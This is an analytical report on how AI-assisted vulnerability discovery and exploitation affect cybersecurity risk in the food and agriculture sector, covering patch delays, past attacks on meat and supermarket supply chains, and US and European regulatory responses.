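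Faster exploits increase exposure proportionally more for a company that already patches quickly. If it installs fixes on day 14, bringing the exploit forward from day 10 to day 1 more than triples its time at risk, from 4 days to 13. For a plant that waits 1,000 days, the same change increases time at risk by less than 1%, from 990 days to 999. Faster exploits therefore remove much of careful companies' advantage. Murphy and Stone (2025) make a similar point in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, warning lagging companies that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough.

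Patching delays did great damage long before attackers had capable AI. Murphy and Stone recount that Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw in 2017, yet WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers. That year, the credit agency Equifax installed an urgent fix within days but missed one old web application, which intruders used to steal records on about 148 million Americans. A food company that doesn't know about every networked sensor and feeder it owns could easily make the same mistake.

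The time-at-risk model omits several factors. Some devices never get a fix, so they stay at risk until the owner replaces or disconnects them. The model also ignores the number of attackers, though twice as many people trying during the same 29 days could do twice as much harm. It also covers only one flaw at a time, so it misses the added exposure if AI helps people find more flaws. Ten flaws at 80 days each give 800 days of total exposure, while 30 flaws at 29 days each give 870. Finally, some attacks need no software flaw, including the French refrigeration attacks if the intruders simply used default passwords.

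### Found, fixed and exploited

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Fixes have come more slowly for software that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic (2026) also searches open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these to the maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of the reported flaws. The other 3,225 went to the maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The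 true number of fixes may be higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But even when a fix is published, users may not have installed it.

Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks the work went faster largely because the companies didn't have to wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough, since the flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that AI helps defenders most when they own the code, and few food companies own the code in their machines.

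Attackers have so far used only a small share of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck study of 1,061 such flaws. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%) by mid-2026, about the same share as for flaws in general. Patrick Garrity, who did the study, concluded that the strongest models were so far more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

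This is good evidence about flaws that researchers report, but much weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers don't report them. In May 2026, Google said it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

The number of exploited flaws can also grow while the percentage exploited stays the same. One per cent of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025 is 480, while one per cent of 100,000 is 1,000. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's count of exploited flaws, which is narrower than VulnCheck's, reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. The flaws may also be getting more serious, since Kovacs (2026) reports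 in *Google* that Google found those discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

### Is AI causing the surge?

The Food and Ag-ISAC told its members in August 2026 that AI-assisted discovery was "driving a surge" in disclosed flaws, and that AI was leaving less time to act on them. As an example, it said 2026 was on course for 66,000 published flaws, 46.3% more than forecast by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

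That example doesn't support the claim. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calculated the 46.3% from January to April alone, when organisations published 20,293 flaws against a forecast of 13,873. He attributed the excess "almost entirely" to two organisations that were adding to the public catalogue faster than before. GitHub, which hosts software projects, was giving catalogue numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere, and VulnCheck was registering flaws that nobody else had claimed. "Mostly" would have been more accurate, because their combined increase over the previous year was 4,339 entries, or about 68% of the excess. Gamblin put the share of flaws credited to AI at less than 1%. Even if many researchers used AI without saying so, it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the excess.

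The forecast was also low. Gamblin's version was 43,757 CVEs for the year, fewer than were published in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives FIRST's central forecast as 59,427, and 66,000 is only 11% above that. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the Asia-Pacific internet registry's summary of FIRST's June update, names both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting as causes, but the ISAC mentioned only AI-assisted discovery.

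Yet the ISAC's claim had probably become true by the time the ISAC published it. Epoch AI (2026) counted only serious flaws from 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft, Cisco and Linux, to leave out less reliable reports. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the monthly record was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. GitHub's cataloguing can't explain this jump, because the only flaws Epoch AI included from GitHub were those in GitHub's own products. Some of the rise may have come from more people looking for flaws, but many of them were presumably looking because AI had made it worthwhile.

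The figure of 66,000 turned out to be far too low. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. The ISAC chose poor evidence for AI's role but, if anything, understated the surge.

### Is there less time to act?

The ISAC also says that attackers can now produce a sample exploit in hours rather than days. It gives no source for this, but other evidence also suggests that attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that, for flaws attackers used, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

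AI may not be responsible for all of that. When many more new flaws appear, the ones attackers use tend to be newer, even if attackers work no faster. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had stayed roughly steady, at about 200 in six months. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. If AI were speeding up every kind of attack, these figures should have risen.

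There is more direct evidence that security fixes now help attackers sooner. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, then use that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has discovered an AI tool designed to do this. Greig describes how an AI agent used by researchers found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was using it, and five more groups had started by the end of the week. The AI's discovery therefore helped only the defenders who could update within days.

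Four days is not a realistic deadline for a production line that stops for maintenance a few times a year.

### Who can use defensive AI?

Companies that make or run widely used software got the most capable defensive models first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50, subject to conditions. Food companies can still benefit indirectly because they buy software from such firms.

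AI's help to defenders may take a long time to reach food plants. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices, and wolfSSL's developers fixed it. A manufacturer that builds wolfSSL into a controller then has to add the fix to its own update and test it. The plant or its service company has to test the update again and wait for a stoppage to install it. AI made finding the flaw much faster, but most of the delay comes from the later steps.

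Speeding up those steps has its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggested rushed fixes were breaking systems. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. A cheese factory can't hire on that scale, and a bad update could stop its production line just as an attack could.

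The ISAC advises food companies not to try to fix every flaw. It recommends two free guides for deciding which flaws matter most: a directive from CISA and a scoring system from FIRST that predicts which flaws attackers will use. Gamblin's analysis supports this approach. He forecast that GitHub would publish 7,773 flaws from May to December and that only 47 would need urgent attention.

Such predictions may work less well for factory equipment, because they are based on past attacks. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's study were in website software, and the next largest groups were network devices, operating systems and server software. The system has few attacks on PLCs to learn from, so a low score for a PLC flaw is less reassuring than the same score for a website flaw.

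When equipment no longer has a supplier, each new flaw that AI finds in it helps only attackers. The ISAC warns that many PLCs may run software for which no fix exists, and the owner usually can't write one, even with a capable model, without the original code and a safe way to install the fix. But new flaws may matter little in the oldest controllers. If a controller obeys any properly formed command, an attacker who can reach it doesn't need a flaw. The owner's best protection is to keep outsiders from reaching the controller, which also works against flaws that nobody has found yet.

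### Does AI monitoring work on OT networks?

AI could also help a food company notice an intruder. The ISAC says AI sorts security alerts, finds connected devices that nobody had listed, and warns when a device behaves strangely. These uses are plausible, but the ISAC cites no trial that measured how many attacks AI caught in a food plant or how many false alarms it raised.

One advantage of OT networks for this kind of monitoring is that their traffic is repetitive. A controller that reads the same sensor every second and communicates with the same two computers all year provides a clear baseline for monitoring software, so a new device or an unusual command should stand out.

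False alarms are the main difficulty, because real attacks are rare. If a system checks 10,000 messages a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff would get ten false alarms a day. At a plant that suffers one real attack a year, that is about 3,650 false alarms for every real attack. A large processor might have another AI model sort through them, but staff at a small dairy would probably stop reading them within a month.

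An attacker may also use ordinary commands, such as the defrost function used in France. Good monitoring software might have detected that the defrosting went on too long, but an independent thermometer would have done so too, and it is easier to test.

Software that acts on its own could do more than raise an alarm, but in a plant it might mistakenly cut off a working cooling system. The AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did well in one short simulation, but it had no real process to keep running. A useful trial would run for months on a real production line and measure how quickly the software noticed planned test attacks, how often it was wrong, and whether anyone responded in time.

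### Where each side has the advantage

The best argument that AI favours attackers is that it could make attacks cheaper. Murphy and Stone write that many poorly protected companies have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better uses for their time. Suppose a small feed mill would pay a $20,000 ransom and one attempt in twenty succeeds, so each attempt earns $1,000 on average. A gang that spends $3,000 worth of skilled labour on each attempt would leave the mill alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the mill becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse.

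Criminals also have to negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest, and AI may not make those things much easier. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken the threat of arrest. Their August 2025 paper is a forecast, so it doesn't show that this has happened. But its description fits much of the food industry well. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

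The argument fits small processors, wholesalers and service companies best, because they have enough money to be worth extorting but often have nobody monitoring their networks. It fits very small farms less well, since a gang may earn too little from one to cover the cost of even a cheap attack. For old controllers, money matters less than how many people can work out how to misuse them, and AI probably increases that number.

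The best argument that AI will favor defenders is that a manufacturer can fix a flaw once for everybody. The manufacturer has the source code and can have AI search it for flaws both before and after selling the product, so an attacker has to find one that the search missed. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer after a risky interim period. Writing for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) makes the same prediction in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. Both companies sell AI and have a commercial interest in this prediction, but it also follows from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, provided that owners install the fixes.

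This applies to the online services behind tractors, irrigation systems and milking robots, where the maker can install a fix for every customer in an afternoon. It also applies to the office software of large food companies, which have staff to manage updates and suppliers that already use AI to look for flaws. It could apply to new equipment too, if that equipment updates safely with little work from the owner.

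The interim period will last longer in food than in most industries. If control systems stay in use for 20 years and plants replace 5% of them each year, only a quarter will be new after five years. Even if every controller sold from now on had no flaws, most of the industry would depend on older ones well into the 2030s.

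## How much damage could such an attack do, and what limits it?

A cyberattack can cost a food company hundreds of millions of dollars without leaving shoppers short of food. The 2021 attack on the meat company JBS reduced US cattle slaughter by about a third of one day's total. Illness among meat workers in spring 2020 reduced US beef production by more than a week and a half's output and emptied some shelves. A cyberattack would have to last much longer or spread much further than any so far to do as much harm.

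### How a stoppage becomes a loss

A plant that makes 100 tonnes of food a day falls 300 tonnes behind if it stops for three days. If it then makes an extra 20 tonnes a day, it catches up in 15 days. Meanwhile, shoppers may notice nothing if shops and warehouses hold enough stock or if rival plants make more. In July 2026, stock kept shoppers from noticing a stoppage at Fairlife, partly because its milk keeps longer than ordinary fresh milk.

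Companies that handle fresh food or live animals have less time to recover from an attack. In a 2022 notice described in ASIS International's *Held Hostage* (2022), the FBI warned that an attack on a meat or dairy plant can quickly spoil products and leave farmers with animals that nobody can process. If the attackers change the process instead of stopping it, the company can lose its stock as well as its sales, as the French supermarkets did.

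How long farmers can wait for a slaughterhouse to reopen depends on the animal. When American slaughterhouses closed in 2020, farmers did not have to cull any cattle, according to Peel's *Beef supply chains and the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). They kept feeding the cattle, which got heavier. Pig farmers had less room to wait, partly because the next batch of piglets needed the barns. Some killed healthy pigs, according to Ma and Lusk's *Concentration and Resilience in the U.S. Meat Supply Chains* (2022). Those closures lasted for weeks, though, and a two-day stoppage like the one at JBS is much easier to absorb.

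Slaughterhouses can add Saturday shifts to make up lost work, but missed fieldwork can be harder to recover because farmers can't extend the planting season. The FBI knew of six ransomware attacks on grain cooperatives during the autumn 2021 harvest and two in early 2022 that could have disrupted supplies of seed and fertiliser. It predicted that a serious disruption to grain would also affect animal feed.

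### Losses to one company

The largest losses have mostly fallen on the companies attacked. The 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op had a combined impact of roughly £270–440 million, according to modelling cited in *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). A 2023 attack cost the fruit company Dole $10.5 million, GAO reports. The drinks company Stoli Group named a 2024 ransomware attack as one of the reasons for its bankruptcy filing.

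These figures can't be added up to give the harm to the food supply. A shopper who finds no sandwiches at Marks & Spencer can buy one at another shop, so a rival gains some of what Marks & Spencer loses. The sales that the wholesaler United Natural Foods lost in 2025 also overstate the harm to shoppers, at least where other wholesalers could fill the orders.

Some attacks have made particular products scarce, though people could eat other foods instead. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (2024) attributes a shortage of cream cheese in the United States before Christmas to an October 2021 attack that closed Schreiber Foods' plants for several days. Supply problems from the pandemic were still common that winter, so the attack may not have been the only cause. In January 2022, ransomware at KP Snacks disrupted supplies of several British crisps and nuts,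 and the company expected the disruption to last until the end of March.

### What happened to beef

Some of the best evidence on larger disruptions comes from the American beef industry, because the government frequently publishes figures on slaughter and prices. Three events removed very different amounts of capacity.

| | Capacity lost at the worst point | How long | Effect on output | Wholesale price |
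|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant fire, 2019 | 5–6% | Four months | No fall over the first three weeks | Up 11% in two weeks, back to normal in about seven |
| Pandemic closures, 2020 | Nearly 40% | About nine weeks | Down 17.9% over the nine weeks | Up about 80% from early April to mid-May |
| JBS attack, 2021 | About 20% | Two days | Slaughter down 22% on the first day and 13% on the second | Already rising before the attack |

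The fire shows how well the industry can absorb the loss of one large plant. According to USDA's *Boxed Beef and Fed Cattle Price Spread Investigation Report* (2020), other plants added Saturday shifts, and the industry slaughtered about 5,000 more cattle in the three weeks after the fire than in the three weeks before. Wholesale prices rose anyway, because shops hurried to secure beef for Labor Day before they knew how serious the fire was. Supermarkets' advertised prices were almost the same as a year earlier.

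Farmers did worse. They had the same number of cattle to sell but fewer plants to sell them to, and the price they got fell by about 12% in five weeks. An attack on a processor can hurt thousands of farms that were never hacked, even if shoppers see no change at the meat counter.

The JBS attack removed more capacity than the fire, but only briefly. Mitchell's *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update* shows that national slaughter fell by 27,000 cattle on Tuesday, June 1, 2021, from a week earlier. On Wednesday it was down 13%, about 16,000 cattle, and by Thursday it was back to normal. Saturday's slaughter was 26% higher than two weeks earlier, as plants apparently began to catch up. Slaughter for the whole week fell 14.5%, partly because Monday was a public holiday. IBISWorld's *Where's the Beef?* (2021) gives the weekly drop as 22%, but this was apparently Tuesday's figure.

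### Did the JBS attack raise meat prices by 25%?

GAO wrote in a November 2026 blog post that the attack caused a supply shortage and a 25% spike in meat prices. The post gives no source for the figure, and the slaughter data make it hard to believe that the attack caused such a rise.

Beef prices were already near a record when ransomware hit JBS in 2021, partly because of Chinese demand and costly animal feed, according to reports from that week collected in Farm Policy News' *JBS Systems Coming Back Online After Ransomware Attack* (2021). IBISWorld found that wholesale prices had risen 43% since the end of March, but JBS's plants were closed for only a few days of that period. Analysts quoted in WGBH's *Put your wallet away* (2021) expected shoppers to pay more only if the stoppage lasted over a week.

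The attack may still have raised wholesale prices for a few days. Australian analysts at Mecardo noted that American wholesale beef prices reached another high that week, while cattle futures (contracts to buy cattle later at a set price) fell. Beef prices also rose and cattle prices fell after the fire. But no public study seems to have separated the attack's effect on shop prices from the rise already under way, and GAO probably attributed to the attack an increase that mostly had other causes.

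GAO also says that the companies in its examples stayed shut until someone paid a ransom. That is wrong for JBS, which had most of its plants running before it paid.

### What it takes to empty the shelves

The pandemic shows what happens when the lost capacity is too large for other plants to replace. Peel found that American beef production over nine weeks was 17.9% lower than a year earlier. Retail prices peaked in June 2020 at 26.2% above the previous June. Shops ran short of some products and rationed others. In Canada, wholesale prices more than doubled while the price of Alberta steers fell by 36%, according to *COVID‐19 and the Canadian cattle/beef sector*.

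Recovery was fairly quick once the workers returned. US beef production had reached the previous year's level by mid-June, and most wholesale prices were back to earlier levels by the end of the month. Shop prices took longer to fall, and farmers spent the summer and autumn working through the backlog of cattle.

Some of the empty shelves came from a jump in demand rather than lost production. In March 2020, before the plant closures, the country was producing more beef than a year earlier, but grocery demand nearly doubled as restaurants closed and people stocked up. Restaurant suppliers had meat but weren't set up to pack and label it for supermarkets. A frightening attack could therefore cause local shortages through panic buying even if plants kept working, although the JBS attack apparently didn't scare people enough to do so.

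The pandemic loss was roughly 25 times as large as the loss from the JBS attack. The pandemic cut output by 17.9% for nine weeks, which equals about 1.6 weeks of normal output. The JBS attack reduced slaughter by around 43,000 cattle, or about 6.5% of a normal week, before counting any later catch-up. To match the pandemic loss, a company with a fifth of the country's capacity would have to stay shut for about eight weeks, with rivals making up none of the lost output.

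No cyberattack has shut a meat company of that size for eight weeks, but a long shutdown is plausible. The chicken processor Hazeldenes needed more than five weeks to recover. If a company as large as JBS stopped completely for five weeks, the country could lose a full week's output. Hazeldenes is much smaller and apparently kept working in part, so a complete five-week shutdown at a company the size of JBS is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

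### Large companies and shared suppliers

A few companies and plants handle most American meat. Four companies buy and slaughter about 85% of grain-fed cattle, according to Grainews' *U.S. livestock* (2021). Ma and Lusk report that in 2019 the 22 largest beef plants, 3.3% of the total, processed about 72% of the cattle. Pork processing is similarly concentrated.

Smaller plants may not make the food supply safer, although many people conclude that they would. Ma and Lusk simulated random plant closures using the beef industry's actual sizes and costs. When each plant had a 10–30% chance of closing, an industry of large plants was more likely to keep its lost output below 20%, while an industry of small plants was more likely to avoid losing over 40%. Output varies more when there are only a few large plants, so very good and very bad results are both more likely. The average difference was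 small, and small plants cost more to run in normal times.

The simulation is good evidence about fires but less useful for cyberattacks, because it models the closure of individual plants rather than whole companies. The attack on JBS stopped plants in several countries because they belonged to the same company. Splitting one large plant into ten small ones would add little protection if all ten still used the same company network.

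Separate companies may also share a weakness. Suppose a country has 100 plants of equal size, and each has a 10% chance of closing in a given month. If the closures are unrelated, about ten plants will close, and there is almost no chance that 40 will. Now suppose all 100 use a controller with the same flaw, and there is a 10% chance that somebody exploits it everywhere at once. The average loss is still ten plants, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all 100 will close.

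Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes, as the refrigeration attacks of 2026 showed. In Ireland, 13 SuperValu shops lost refrigeration in November, and the owner said the problem was limited to one model of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Refrigeration disruptions hit supermarkets across Europe amid cybersecurity concerns* (2026). The harm spread among shops that shared this model but did not reach those with other equipment.

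An attack can spread through software suppliers in the same way. In July 2021, ransomware at a business-software company led to further attacks on its clients, including farm cooperatives. A farmer who switched from one of those cooperatives to another might have found that the new one used the same software.

### What keeps the damage down

Frozen stocks provide only a limited buffer. Peel calculated that all the beef in American cold storage in 2019 equaled less than a week of normal production. Much of it, such as burger trimmings and meat waiting for export, was also poorly suited to replacing lost production.

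Spare capacity was more useful after the fire, but it varies from year to year. University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Understanding the Tyson Lexington Plant Closure* notes that some beef plants have recently run well below normal because there are fewer cattle to slaughter. Those plants could take on extra work in an emergency. But idle plants cost money, and when a company closes one for that reason, the country has less spare capacity to fall back on.

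Shoppers can switch to other food unless the same event has disrupted that too. Choices' *The Impact of COVID-19 on United States Meat and Livestock Markets* describes how poultry, pork and beef processors all cut back or closed in 2020. After the French attack, shoppers could still use the roughly 93% of supermarkets that the attackers hadn't hit.

Early detection also limits the loss. SuperValu's owner said its monitoring systems raised the alarm, and the shops stopped selling chilled and frozen food but kept selling everything else. Independent alarms protected the French blood service's stock. Workers can also keep some plants running by hand.

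### Could an attack make people ill?

No cyberattack on a food company is publicly known to have made anyone ill. GAO warns that an attack on the sector "could result in unsafe food", but describes no such case in its summary. In a blog post, GAO says that attacks have led to product recalls, but not which products were recalled or whether anyone became ill.

Food companies check critical steps, such as heating and chilling, with separate measurements and keep records of the results. They also test products and hold food back if a result is wrong or a record is missing. If a problem is discovered after delivery, a recall can remove any food that people haven't yet eaten. These precautions usually turn a possible safety problem into a financial one. SuperValu's shops, for example, gave up sales of chilled food rather than risk selling something unsafe.

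The lack of known illnesses from these attacks is better evidence against large outbreaks than small ones. Health officials would probably investigate if hundreds of people fell ill after eating the same product. A few cases of food poisoning might never lead anyone to a factory, let alone to a cyberattack. Still, there is no sign that attackers have caused even a small outbreak, and there is far stronger evidence that attacks have led to spoiled stock and lost sales.

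### Are warnings of a large shortage realistic?

Some warnings describe disasters that have never happened. The Record's *The government isn’t ready for cyber chaos* opens with out-of-control tractors and lorries full of rotting food stuck on highways. These scenarios are meant to show what officials should prepare for, and include no estimate of how likely they are.

The Internet Security Alliance's *Food is on the Front Line of Nation-State Cyber Attacks* makes a more testable claim, that supply chains have so little reserve capacity that even short disruptions could cause price spikes and shortages. Peel's cold storage figures support the idea that stocks are small. But the JBS attack disrupted a fifth of American beef capacity, and slaughter recovered in two days. The fire removed less capacity for much longer, and other plants made up for the loss. The warning seems right about long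 disruptions to a large share of an industry, but too pessimistic about short ones.

Past experience is a poorer guide to repeated attacks, because a fire ends and sick workers recover, but an attacker can come back. If attackers kept attacking the same companies, each restart could take longer, and the extra Saturday shifts that helped after the fire might not be possible.

Attacks in many countries at once could also make it harder for countries to help each other. After a wave like the one in November 2026, a maker of specialised equipment might not have enough technicians to help customers in every affected country. Trade wouldn't necessarily collapse, though. The pandemic also disrupted many countries, yet American beef imports jumped in July 2020, after the plant closures.

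An attack would be worse still if it physically damaged equipment at many plants. The fire closed one plant for four months, while JBS restarted within days because its machines still worked. An attack that required repairs as long as the fire's, at as many plants as the pandemic disrupted, could be worse than anything in the beef data. No known attack on the food industry has done nearly that much damage. AI could make a long campaign against many companies cheaper to run, but the companies would still have different machines and people who can switch them off.

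The evidence also comes mostly from rich countries, where a family that can't find beef can usually afford something else. A smaller disruption could do more harm in a country that depends on one staple food or a few importers. No one seems to have measured a shortage caused by a cyberattack in such a country, so the American data can't show how large one would be.

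## What are governments, equipment makers and AI developers doing?

European law puts security duties on larger food companies and on makers of connected equipment. American measures mostly put duties on government agencies, which haven't carried out all of them. AI developers block many harmful requests and limit who can use their strongest models for hacking, mainly under their own policies. Small farms have almost no duties under these measures, so most of the protection they get comes through their suppliers. Europe's strictest equipment rules start in December 2027 and will mostly cover new products.

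### What GAO found in the United States

A 2021 US defence law lists what federal agencies must do for the industries they help protect. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) share responsibility for food and farming. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared their cybersecurity work with the law's 16 requirements. The agencies had met 11 fully and the other five only partly or not at all.

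The FDA and USDA meet 11 of their 16 responsibilities for helping protect the food sector from cyber threats, which Geller (2026) describes as "only some" in *Federal agencies missing opportunities to help protect food sector from cyber threats*. The five unmet responsibilities all concern information sharing and emergency preparedness, which matter most once an attack has begun. According to *GAO reports cyber threat problems at FDA and USDA* (Beach, 2026), the FDA had not met a requirement to plan for food-related cyber emergencies. GAO also reports that the two agencies don't give CISA real-time information about threats and have not rehearsed for a cyberattack on the sector since 2024.

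Good information sharing might have limited the damage from the European refrigeration attacks, which came in two waves three weeks apart. It might not have saved the first shops, because equipment overheated for about six hours overnight. But an agency that learned in October which equipment was involved would have had time to warn other owners before the second wave, by telephone if necessary.

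Both agencies told GAO that they lacked money and staff. The Record reported in 2024 that USDA's Office of Homeland Security, which does this work among many other duties, had 55 employees and a budget of $1 million. The budget presumably excludes most of their pay, since it comes to about $18,000 per employee. Even so, it is only about 50 cents for each of the country's 1.9 million farms. Industry groups also told GAO that layoffs and turnover at federal agencies had disrupted their work, and one said its main contact had left. GAO interviewed only six groups, so others may have had better experiences.

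GAO made five recommendations asking Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, and USDA to finish the work on information sharing and emergencies, and to assess whether they should move money to it or request more. HHS agreed with the three it received, but USDA disagreed with its two and asked GAO to remove them or direct them elsewhere. GAO stands by all five but cannot enforce them, so USDA may do nothing unless Congress steps in.

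The audit shows whether the agencies did what the law requires, which is easier to establish than whether those measures prevent attacks. A department could hold an exercise every year and learn nothing from it, but officials who have never practised for an attack are likely to lose time working out whom to call.

None of these 16 requirements obliges a farm or factory to do anything. The most direct help for small businesses is advice, such as the Food and Ag-ISAC's 2026 cybersecurity guide, which Sivesind describes. The guide is free, but nobody seems to have measured how many farmers read it or changed anything afterwards.

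### Bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act on February 26, 2025. The bill would require the agriculture secretary to assess cyber threats to the sector every two years and hold a crisis exercise every year for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025*. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB754 Compare Versions* (2025) lists six Republicans and one Democrat as the Senate version's original sponsors. PolicyRisk lists the House version as still in committee.

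A similar requirement got further as part of the farm bill, the package of farm and food laws that Congress tries to renew about every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) compares the House and Senate versions. The Senate committee's bill would require USDA to assess the sector's cyber risks, hold exercises and involve industry in both. The House bill, which passed by 224 votes to 200 in April, had no comparable provision. The Senate committee rejected its bill by one vote in August, then approved it by one vote in September.

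On December 6, 2026, the leaders of Congress's two agriculture committees released an agreed 1,370-page farm bill. Congress has until December 11 to pass it with a year-end funding package, according to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*.

The Senate's cybersecurity requirement would probably make only a modest difference, even if it became law. USDA already has the power to hold exercises and share information, so the requirement would mainly oblige it to do so. The agencies say their problem is a lack of money and staff. The Congressional Research Service mentions no funding for the requirement, although it gives amounts for much smaller matters, such as $725,000 a year to fit tractors with roll bars. An obligation might help USDA argue for a bigger budget, or it might just become another duty that GAO finds unmet.

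Members of Congress introduced at least four farm cybersecurity bills in 2025, according to *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies*. One of them, the Cybersecurity in Agriculture Act, would provide $25 million a year from 2026 to 2030 and create five regional centres (Flammini, 2025, *Bipartisan bill designed to protect ag from cybersecurity attacks*). That annual sum is 25 times the 2024 budget of USDA's homeland security office. Another, Representative Don Bacon's American Agricultural Security Act, would set up at least one university centre for research and training.

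A regional centre could be more useful to a small farm than a national risk assessment, because its staff could inspect the equipment in person. A national assessment may also miss small farms if it relies on publicly reported attacks. Doug Jacobson of Iowa State University says in the same article that the theft of $5,000 from a farmer "doesn't make the news".

The agreed farm bill may also affect farm security through loans. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on precision agriculture (farming with satellite guidance, sensors and similar technology) in a federal loan programme. Such loans would be a good place for basic security conditions, because they reach farmers who are choosing equipment.

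### Europe's response to the refrigeration attacks

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began coordinating a response on November 3, the day after that month's wave of attacks. It said the attacks on supermarkets in several countries were connected and held two meetings that morning, according to Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026). One was for EU bodies, including the police agency Europol, and the other was for national authorities, through a network for managing large cyber crises. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, declined to blame anyone.

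On November 9, France blamed an Iranian military unit for the October attack and said it would seek European sanctions, CircleID's *France Blames Iran’s Revolutionary Guards for Cyberattack on 700 Supermarkets* reported. The next day, the EU backed France and raised the possibility of a joint response, according to Tageblatt's *Hackerangriffe auf Kühlanlagen* (2026).

Sanctions can freeze assets and stop people from travelling, which may matter to an officer with savings in Europe. But the EU had already sanctioned Iran's Revolutionary Guards before the attack, so further sanctions seem unlikely to achieve much. If somebody else carried out the second wave in November, sanctions over the October attack would not affect them. Sanctions also don't make refrigeration controllers harder for attackers to reach.

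### Which food companies does NIS2 cover?

The EU's main cybersecurity law for important industries is NIS2, a 2022 directive. It covers medium-sized and larger food companies that do wholesale distribution or industrial production and processing. Companies generally meet the size threshold if they have at least 50 staff, or both annual turnover and total assets above €10 million. A dairy with 200 workers is covered, but family farms almost never are, because they are small and growing food isn't usually considered industrial production.

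More surprisingly, the NIS2 directive's list of food activities doesn't include retail. A supermarket chain with a large wholesale business falls under NIS2 because of that business, but a separately owned shop may not. Many French supermarkets belong to cooperatives of independent shopkeepers, so the directive may not apply to many of the places where food spoiled in October. National governments can extend the rules further.

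NIS2 requires companies to assess their risks, control who can access their systems, prepare for outages and consider the security of their direct suppliers. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The supplier rule can also affect businesses the directive doesn't cover. For example, a large meat processor might require its refrigeration contractor to use better passwords, which could also benefit the contractor's smaller customers.

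These duties apply to the systems a company uses, whatever their age. A cheese factory cannot exclude a 20-year-old controller just because it predates the directive. But the measures need only be proportionate to the risk, so the factory doesn't have to replace the controller, and moving it to a separate network may be enough.

It is too early to say how well NIS2 works for food, and there seems to be no published comparison of attacks on covered and uncovered food companies. Governments had until October 17, 2024, to write it into national law. In May 2025, the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including France, that they hadn't fully done so. For most food companies, regulators step in only after they see signs of a problem, so a company may ignore its duties for years before anyone checks. Fines for food companies can reach €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is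 higher, which is enough to worry a large processor.

### New rules for connected equipment

While NIS2 regulates the companies that use equipment, two other European laws regulate the equipment itself. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost any product that connects to a device or network, and the Machinery Regulation expands the safety rules for machines to include protection against tampering.

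| European rule | Applies from | Who has to comply | Does it cover equipment already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | October 2024, through national laws | Medium and large food processors and wholesalers | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of attacks and exploited flaws | September 11, 2026 | Makers of connected products | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Makers of machinery | Only after a substantial modification |
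| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | December 11, 2027 | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | Only after a substantial modification |

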